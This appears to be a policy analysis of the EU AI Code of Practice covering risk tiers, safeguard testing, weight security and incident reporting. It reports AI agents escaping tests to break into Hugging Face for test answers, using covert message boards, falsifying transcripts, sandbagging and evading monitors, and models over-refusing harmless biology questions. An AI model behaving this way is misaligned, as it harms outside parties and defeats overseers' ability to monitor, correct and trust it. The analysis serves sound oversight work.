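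The release also shows why the parts of a safety margin are not independent. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. If a model can do this, both the test results and an important safeguard become less reliable, so a company that has set aside a small allowance for each should increase both.

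The Code requires a risk tier that the model has not reached. Astra is rated Critical for cyber offence, the highest level in OpenAI's 2025 framework. If OpenAI uses these levels as its risk tiers, it now needs a higher one for cyber offence.

### Forecasting the next tier

For every risk that has tiers, the company must estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, included a section for these estimates in its Framework template.

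A company needs the forecast because safeguards take time to build. Suppose the company in the example sees a 10% chance of reaching tier 3 by March 2028 and a 50% chance by September 2028, and needs nine months to build the safeguards for that tier. If it accepts a 10% chance of not being ready, it must start by June 2027, when it releases its tier 2 model. If it waits until December 2027, it accepts a 50% chance. Without a forecast, the company might start only when a test shows that the model has reached tier 3.

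A provider can have little warning that a model might reach a higher risk level. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cyber capabilities. Other High models followed, and by early August the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it still described that update as future work.

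Companies may base their estimates on joint surveys and forecasts. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office meets the companies that signed the Code, discussed joint forecasts in March 2026. Pooling makes sense because a single company may have reasons to bias its forecast towards an early date, which impresses investors, or a late one, which postpones expensive safeguards. But a useful joint forecast would draw on results from unreleased models, which competitors are reluctant to share and which competition law may prevent them from sharing. An average could also hide that one company is far ahead of the others. The AI Office should therefore ask for each company's own estimate as well.

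### Should companies set their own limits?

The main objection to Measure 4.1 is that companies set the limits that others use to judge them. A company that wants to release a model can define its tiers so that the model falls just below the next tier. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an advocacy organisation, objects that OpenAI chose the Critical threshold, designed the scale and made the assessment. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can say how the rating compares with another developer's.

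CSET acknowledges that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, but points out that they must define it in advance, which makes it harder to relax just before a release. This helps only as long as the Framework stays the same. A company may update its Framework at any time if it records the reasons, and companies have changed their frameworks before.

Competition gives providers a motive to loosen their own criteria for acceptable risk. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

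The argument for such clauses is that holding back a second dangerous model prevents little harm once people can use the first. In the hospital example, suppose a rival's model has already raised the attackers' success rate from 1% to 1.5%. A second model that helps them equally adds nothing to the EUR 300 million of expected harm, so it would stay under any ceiling on added harm. But if every company reasons like this, the least careful one determines the level of risk for all of them. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its rival limits the damage only slightly, because the rival may have almost no safeguards.

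A company can avoid this problem by comparing its model with the tools available at a fixed date instead of those currently on the market. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. The AI Office could ask every company to use a fixed baseline in its tiers.

Scientific uncertainty is a good argument for letting providers set their own limits. Nobody yet knows how much harm a given test score corresponds to, and tests go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks from known flaws, and OpenAI had to build a newer version of the test because the model might have seen the old tasks in training. A legal limit based on ExploitBench could no longer have distinguished Astra from a more dangerous model.

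However, this argument supports letting companies choose their tests far more than letting them choose how much harm is acceptable. How large a risk of closed hospitals Europeans should bear is a political question, and AI companies have no special expertise in it. They also receive the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm. And each company considers only its own models, so ten companies could each stay within a ceiling of EUR 60 million in expected harm a year and together add EUR 600 million.

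Under the Code, the duty to justify the limits and the AI Office's review are supposed to constrain this discretion. The justification in the Model Report must include details of the safety margin, and the Office sees these justifications from all signatories. If one company accepts EUR 60 million of added harm and another accepts EUR 600 million for the same risk, the Office can ask the second company why. But it can do this only if the companies express their limits in comparable terms, and the Code allows limits to be expressed in either euros or words.

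Governments could set the limits themselves, as they do in aviation and nuclear power. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies decide how much risk is too much, use this to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions, but it argues that regulators are ultimately the most appropriate bodies to define acceptable risk. The Michael Dukakis Institute more modestly proposes a registry of models that have crossed significant thresholds, with the evaluations and required safeguards for each.

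OpenAI now wants limits that apply to more than one company. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants AI developers to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. An agreement would reduce the pressure to match the least careful rival, but developers would still be setting their own limits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to enact safety and security requirements and to support a slower pace of development through incentives and monitoring, but leaves concrete proposals on pace for later.

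A legal ceiling in euros would be hard to enforce at present. The added harm in the example ranges from EUR 40 million to EUR 400 million, so the company could argue that it was below a limit of EUR 60 million, and the AI Office could hardly prove otherwise. Capability tiers that apply to all companies would be more practical. The Office could start with a tier for models that find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help, since OpenAI has already shown that a company can test for this. It could require minimum safeguards for that tier and let companies choose stricter ones.

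## Reducing risks and testing the safeguards

The company in the hospital example has a ceiling of EUR 60 million, and its safety margin doubles every estimate. It can therefore release its model only if its safeguards cut the expected added harm from EUR 100 million a year to EUR 30 million or less, a reduction of at least 70%. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk.

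Commitment 5 of the Code covers safety mitigations, which make the model less dangerous when people use it, and Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which keep the model from being stolen or leaked. Companies already rely heavily on such measures. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

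### Where each safeguard acts

Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations and leaves the choice to the company. The most familiar ones act on the training data, the model's behaviour, its inputs and outputs, or people's access to it. In the hospital scenario, criminals gain access to the model, bypass its safeguards, use it to find an unknown software flaw and write an attack program, and break in before the software's maker can distribute a fix. Each safeguard stops this sequence at a different step.

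If a company leaves dangerous material out of the training data, the model may never learn to find the flaw or write the program. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls this capability limitation and describes it as common for language models. It can fail if a user supplies the missing material in a conversation. It also suits some risks much better than others. Instructions for obtaining a dangerous virus make up a tiny part of biology, so a company can remove them without losing much else. Finding flaws in software, however, relies largely on ordinary programming skill, which the company wants to sell.

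A company can also train the model to refuse, so that it doesn't write the attack program for the criminals even though it still could. Refusals fail when someone disguises a request well enough. The training can also have side effects, which the company must describe in its Model Report. For example, the Code says that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to spot.

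Filters are separate programs that check users' messages and the model's answers, so they can block a request that the model would have fulfilled. A company can usually update a filter faster than it can retrain a model. But a filter that checks each message separately will miss an attack split across several harmless-looking messages, and a filter only protects the services where the company has switched it on.

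Staged access acts on the first link by limiting who can use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, each of which had to meet security requirements. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic was then withholding such models from the general public because it lacked sufficient safeguards against serious misuse. Staging also helps with the last link in the hospital scenario, because defenders can repair flaws before criminals have the model. It fails if someone steals or misuses a partner's account, or if a rival offers an equally capable model to everyone.

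Suppose the company in the example uses both refusals and filters. It estimates that refusals remove 60% of the added harm, leaving EUR 40 million, and that filters remove half of the rest. Together they remove 80% and leave EUR 20 million, or EUR 40 million after the doubling margin. This is below the ceiling, so the company can release the model if its other risks are also acceptable. But the calculation is valid only if the filters still remove half of the harm from requests that get past the refusals. If the same disguise gets past both, the filters add nothing, and the margin doubles the remaining EUR 40 million to EUR 80 million.

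### Testing the safeguards

Appendix 3.3 of the European Commission's text requires the company to test its safeguards more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them. The company must consider whether they work as planned, whether anyone (including the model) has bypassed or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. It must also test them under attack. In the Model Report, it must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the case for release depends on the safeguards.

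How much a filter reduces harm depends on both its refusal rate and what the company does after it blocks a request. If a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, a criminal who tries 50 versions has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. If the company suspends the account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to 23% per account.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest recent assessments of safeguards. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions about biology. A model should refuse 398 of these when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144, many of which are harmless but come close to dangerous topics. The researchers asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. They counted requests blocked by the provider's filter as refusals, and had three other AI models vote on most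 of the remaining answers.

The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the hazardous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, whereas most models answered more than 98%. The same topic, which the researchers do not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous requests that each of the four strictest models wrongly answered. An attacker needs only one weak topic, so a company should report results by topic as well as the average.

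The results also changed quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four models again on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first round:

| Model | Hazardous requests refused, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

A company that relied on GPT-5.5's first result would have overestimated its safeguards by 15 percentage points. This is a good reason to rerun such tests at trigger points, even when the company believes nothing has changed. Other developers can use the same questions, which makes models easier to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 64.6% for its model, the second highest of the 13 models it compares.

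BioTIER measures how a model responds to direct questions that do not try to get around its safeguards. It does not check whether the answers are correct or useful. To test models against determined attackers, the research organisation FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend, using FAR.AI's tools, to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For the weakest model, $58 was enough to find a method that worked in every field tested. Two models withstood every attack, and FAR.AI puts the cost of defeating them at more than $14,000.

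That is a large difference, but $14,000 is still a small sum for criminals who hope to extort money from 20 hospitals. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and found that expertise made some models much easier to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes general methods that defeated the safeguards of every system the institute tested. But the expert time needed to find such a method for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The institute passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the gaps and report back, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

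A company should therefore assume that skilled attackers can defeat its safeguards, and estimate how many of the attackers in its scenario have the skill, time and money to do so. The five criminals in the hospital scenario have ordinary programming skills, so good safeguards might stop most groups like them, but would do much less against a hostile state.

### When a test changes the decision

In October 2027, the company in the example learns of a simple trick that bypasses its safeguards. It repeats its tests with the trick and finds that refusals now remove only a third of the added harm and filters only a quarter of the rest. This leaves EUR 50 million of the original EUR 100 million, so the safeguards remove 50% instead of 80%. With the margin, the remaining harm counts as EUR 100 million, above the ceiling of EUR 60 million.

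The company must now reconsider its decision. Retraining the model could take weeks, so in the meantime it lets only vetted security firms use the model to write attack programs. If this removes half of the remaining harm, EUR 25 million is left, which counts as EUR 50 million. The model could stay on the market, as long as the vetted firms don't create much new risk.

In the example, 80% was also a weak basis for release because the company needed at least 70%, which left a margin of only ten percentage points. BioTIER found that refusal rates changed by more than that in three of the four models it tested twice. Refusal rates and harm reduction are different measures, but a company whose safeguards can change this much should want a larger margin.

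### The cost of blocking too much

The company could have made its filters strict enough to stop almost every harmful request, but nearly all requests are harmless, so even a small error rate affects many innocent users. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It then blocks about 105 harmless questions for every dangerous one it stops.

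Some of those questions will come from people working to prevent the same harm. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of tools that predict how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads, which can guide vaccine development but could also be misused to design a more harmful virus. In cybersecurity, Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work. If hospital staff can't use a model to test and repair their software, a defensive benefit that might have reduced the harm from the model's release is lost.

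One of the Code's recitals encourages targeted methods that address a risk while preserving useful abilities, such as reducing biological risk without unduly reducing a model's value for biomedical work. According to the recital, this precision takes more technical effort. BioTIER provides some evidence that targeted methods can work. In the second test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the hazardous requests, while its results on harmless questions changed by no more than about two points. The strictest models wrongly refused mainly questions close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous, so a clearer definition of dangerous knowledge would probably help them too.

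The recital gives the company an argument for precise safeguards, but no measure in the Code limits how much harmless work those safeguards may block. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting both how often safeguards block harmless requests and how easily people can get around them. The AI Office could reasonably ask for both figures, because a company can easily improve either by neglecting the other.

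### Trusted access programmes

Trusted access programmes give vetted users fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a specialised model to a limited group in May. The Decoder describes three levels of access: the public model, a version with relaxed filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions and is for authorised attempts to break into systems.

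Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also has three tiers. Applicants must verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic normally retains their data to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access. When reviewing applications, it considers whether someone could divert the capabilities to other uses or compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the most restricted tier, so a European company that protects hospitals may need a foreign government's approval to get the best tools.

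These programmes need their own assessment because tests of the public version don't show what happens when the company removes some of its safeguards. Suppose the company in the example gives access to 300 security firms, and each firm has a 1 in 2,500 chance per year of losing control of an account in a way that leads to an attack costing EUR 50 million. The programme then adds EUR 6 million to expected yearly harm (300 ÷ 2,500 × 50). Adding the EUR 25 million from ordinary users brings the total to EUR 31 million, or EUR 62 million with the margin, which is slightly above the ceiling. If stronger login requirements halve the chance of losing an account, the total falls to EUR 28 million, or EUR 56 million with the margin.

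Vetting users also does not prevent the model's own mistakes. An honest security firm could still cause serious damage if its model attacked the wrong network. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that OpenAI trained its new security model on a simulation of that incident, so that it would respect limits on which systems it may access. OpenAI also added identity and account security requirements and more monitoring.

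The Code's definition of a model covers versions with few or no safeguards, and the Model Report must describe how the versions' safeguards and risks differ. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that evaluations had largely focused on standard public releases and had given trusted access programmes less consistent attention. GovAI recommends that companies evaluate these programmes separately and add oversight where they relax the model's own restrictions. This seems clearly right, because the versions with the fewest restrictions are the most useful to an attacker.

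### Protecting the model from theft

Filters, account checks and trusted access work only while the company controls the model. A thief who copies its parameters, also called weights, can run it elsewhere without these protections. Commitment 6 therefore requires the company to set a Security Goal, which specifies which attackers its security measures must withstand.

The security goal must cover both non-state outside attackers and insiders. The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. Insiders include a disgruntled employee, a spy on the staff or a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

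The Code's minimum list of attackers does not include hostile states, but a company must add any others it expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. If a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, the company would struggle to argue that no state would want to steal it.

Appendix 4 lists the measures. The company must keep a register of every place where it stores the weights, encrypt them in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. It must limit who and what can access them, and recheck these permissions at least every six months. It must also check the background of staff with access, isolate models so that they can't copy themselves elsewhere, and have people test the security by trying to break in. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

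One listed method limits how fast data can leave an interface. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If no more than 10 gigabytes can leave each day, a thief needs 100 days to copy the model, which gives the security team much more time to notice.

These duties last until the company securely deletes the weights or makes them available for public download. A retired model on an old server still needs protection, but nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download. For the same reason, the Code exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a publicly downloadable one. The Code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths. A careful company would use the exemption only if the public model is at least as good at the dangerous tasks, because its own model could be worse at most things but still better at cyberattacks.

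### Models that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights ends the security duties but not the safety duties, and it makes most safety mitigations much weaker. People who run the model on their own computers can leave out the filters, and the company can't suspend their accounts. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing. The Code lists such fine-tuning among the attacks that safeguards must withstand, and requires companies to choose safeguards suited to how they release the model.

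The company in the example should assume that attackers will remove both the refusals and the filters. The added harm is then EUR 100 million again, or EUR 200 million with the margin, so the company can't publish the weights. It could publish them only if the estimate without user-removable safeguards were at most EUR 30 million, for instance because the model was much worse at writing attack programs.

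The company also cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. To comply with a US government directive, Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, only days after unveiling them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). This would not have worked if Anthropic had published the weights. In the example, the company could still reconsider its decision in October 2027, but the criminals would keep their copies.

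Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it in detail and lets a hospital run it without sending patient data to anyone. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes a tiered approach: developers share more capable models openly when they have shown that this is safe, and restrict access when there is a credible threat of misuse. The Code permits something similar, since it lists withholding the weights at first as one form of staged access.

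One company's restraint does not bind the others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the best downloadable model refused only 47.1% of hazardous requests. It estimates that the most capable closed models are only about four months ahead of downloadable ones, and argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive alternatives are freely available.

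This is a strong argument against relying on safeguards alone, but a delay is more valuable than it implies. The first partners in Anthropic's staged release found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in about two months. If the maker of the hospitals' software fixes the flaw in that time and the hospitals install the fix, criminals can no longer use the flaw, whichever model they download later.

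## Monitoring after release and learning from incidents

The company in the hospital example learned only in October 2027, four months after release, that a simple trick bypassed its safeguards. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires companies to look for such information for as long as a model is on the market. Commitment 9 requires them to investigate serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.

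### What a company must watch for

A company should gather information that lets it judge whether the model's risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. It must also make its best efforts to collect evidence for its forecast of the next risk tier. It looks at the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. If it builds the model into its own products, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it must monitor the model there too.

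The Code lists example monitoring methods, which the company must consider but need not all adopt. Some methods, such as feedback forms, anonymous channels and rewards for finding flaws, collect reports from other people. Others examine use directly, for instance by analysing logs in ways that protect users' privacy. The company can also search code repositories, known malware, forums and social media for traces of its model. To find serious incidents, it must also review sources such as police reports, news coverage and incident databases, and make it easier for customers and others to report incidents.

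A company that runs the model on its own servers can see much of how people use it. If the criminals in the hospital scenario spread their work over ten accounts so that no single account looks suspicious, the company may still notice that all ten paid with the same card and asked about the same remote-access software. It can also read the model's reasoning, which users normally can't see. But it may have promised some business customers not to keep their data, and it can't see what the criminals do with the attack program after they copy it.

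Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can no longer use logs, accounts or the model's hidden reasoning to monitor what they do with it. It can still look for modified versions that people upload, posts in which they describe what they did, and malware that security firms have analysed. Criminals who keep quiet will probably leave no trace linking them to the model. The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, so a company that detects few incidents will have to file few reports.

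### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, a model could break into a company's systems and copy all its data, and this would not count as a serious incident.

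The Commission's guidelines and the Code both fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

### Reports and deadlines

Suppose the company in the example learns on Monday 10 January 2028 that criminals used its model to break into three hospitals. Its deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

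| What the model's involvement led to | Time for the first report | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 12 January |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 15 January |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 20 January |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 25 January |

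The company must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, even if it isn't certain. The break-ins are cybersecurity breaches, so it must report by 15 January. Whether the two-day deadline applies is debatable. If the hospitals restore their records after two weeks, the company could argue that the disruption was reversible. But on 10 January it can't know whether they will, so a careful company would report by 12 January.

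The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the AI Office. The company may say that it doesn't yet know something. Until it resolves the incident, it must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. If it sends the first report on 12 January, for example, the next two are due by 9 February and 8 March. If it then resolves the incident on 20 March, the final report is due within 60 days, by 19 May.

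The later reports must add a root cause analysis, which explains what the model produced, why, and which safeguards failed. In the example, the filter let the requests through because it checked each account separately. It did so because the company had never tested it against an attack spread over several accounts, since its risk scenario assumed one account per criminal. If the analysis stopped at the filter, the company would improve the filter but keep the mistaken scenario.

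According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because companies may fear that a report will be used against them. The Commission published a template for the reports in November 2025.

### Near misses

If a hospital's security staff had noticed the criminals in time and locked them out, this would have been a near miss. It could oblige the company to update its Model Report, but it would not start any of the deadlines in the table. Under the Code, providers report data on near misses mainly as part of the report on a serious incident, when the monitoring data suggest a connection. The AI Office may therefore learn of a series of warning signs only after the accident has happened.

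This is a significant weakness, because near misses are usually more common than accidents and can expose the same faults. LawAI, a legal research institute, has proposed a better rule for California's AI law. Developers would have to report certain observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, even if no harm resulted. They would also report other near misses they consider important for public safety. A similar list would suit the EU, because a company can usually tell that its model has left a test environment long before it knows how much harm this did.

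### Why records must exist beforehand

A company needs to start collecting evidence before it discovers an incident. By the time of discovery, the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten, according to one of the Code's recitals in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. If the company in the example deletes its logs after 30 days and the criminals found the software flaw in November, by January it can no longer reconstruct how they found it. The Code requires companies to keep the documentation they gather on serious incidents for at least five years.

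The records also need protection from the model. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts, according to Bastians and Herbosch. A company that relied only on its agents' own accounts could have reached the wrong conclusion.

### How OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models got out of their test environment. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and get onto the internet.

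The agents were trying to get the answers to the test, ExploitGym. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, found users' passwords or similar credentials exposed on the internet, and used them together with previously unknown software flaws to break in. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The attack didn't improve their scores, because many of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would require more.

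In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and the improvised message board, but advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' heavy use crashed the software service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

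Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model the system used. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm alerted OpenAI to activity by agents inside its own systems that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials. The two companies compared their evidence on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

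OpenAI informed the public on 21 July and also notified the EU authorities. If it became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July under the Code's five-day rule. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. OpenAI voluntarily arranged one with METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

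### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and locked away the weights of the model that had led the attack. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. It already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. In training, it is rewarding models for recognising impossible tasks and stopping safely.

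OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight, and they may do worse against misbehaviour that the company hasn't seen before. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting a problem in one record is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions of them. If a company runs 5 million agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alarm in one of every 10,000, staff get 500 false alarms a day. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 250 hours of work every day.

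Escalation rules may therefore matter more than the monitors. On 27 June, the alarm worked and staff found the cause, but the test continued. A rule to stop the test by default would have addressed that failure if staff had treated the alarm as severe.

### Was the break-in reportable?

Bastians and Herbosch argue that it was, but only because of some favourable facts. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure and suffered no physical damage, so their argument depends on the extension to serious cybersecurity breaches. That extension evidently covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. The Code also covers breaches that a model's involvement led to indirectly.

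Another difficulty is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that led the attack, and could have argued that it had nothing to report if only that model had been involved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part, and this brought the incident within the Act. OpenAI then had to include information about the internal model, because a report without it would hardly be useful.

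Küsters thinks the case probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The argument that the incident was reportable seems stronger, since the exemption can hardly be meant to protect a break-in at another company. Still, Küsters's view is reasonable enough that another provider might rely on it.

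Two other OpenAI cases show how much incident reporting depends on interpretation. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In the spring, its agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI did report this case, but the Commission would not say when. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the wiki case, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any.

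US state laws are no better at catching such cases. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), three of the four categories of reportable incident in the laws of California, New York and Illinois require actual harm. The fourth requires, among other things, that the incident show materially increased catastrophic risk. A company may be unable to judge this without the investigation that a report is meant to trigger.

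The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that position, companies will have to treat their own tests as a source of risk even when no reporting duty applies.

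### Similar cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

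These cases complicate the problem of models that recognise tests, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage. A company therefore can't treat reckless behaviour in a simulation as harmless, and the test environment has to be safe even if the model is wrong about where it is.

Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). None were processed. Anthropic reported the episode to the US government and disclosed it publicly in October.

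Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model found information online and guessed credentials whose use it treated as permitted. Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

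Outsiders played a large part in uncovering these problems. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, outside researchers found the takeover of the wiki, and UK government testers reported a further incident with a Claude model. OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms, but linked its models to Hugging Face only after the break-in. Anthropic, Google and Meta deserve credit for disclosing or confirming their own cases, but this does not show whether monitoring caught the incidents at the time or someone found the traces weeks later.

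The tests produced the incidents but did not reveal the problem beforehand. ExploitGym measured whether a model could exploit software flaws, not whether it would attack an outside company to get the test answers. A model could have scored badly and still been dangerous to test.

### From an incident back to the assessment

After the Hugging Face case, any company with a similar model should have updated its assessment, starting with its risk scenarios. The cyber offence scenario in the hospital example begins with five criminals. The new scenario does not require anyone to be malicious, because it starts when a company's own staff give a model an impossible task. It also includes cooperation between agents that the company meant to keep apart.

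The new scenario requires new evaluations. OpenAI built one to measure how readily a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that the safeguards for customers help a great deal, but also that results for the released product are weak evidence about how risky it is to test the model without those safeguards.

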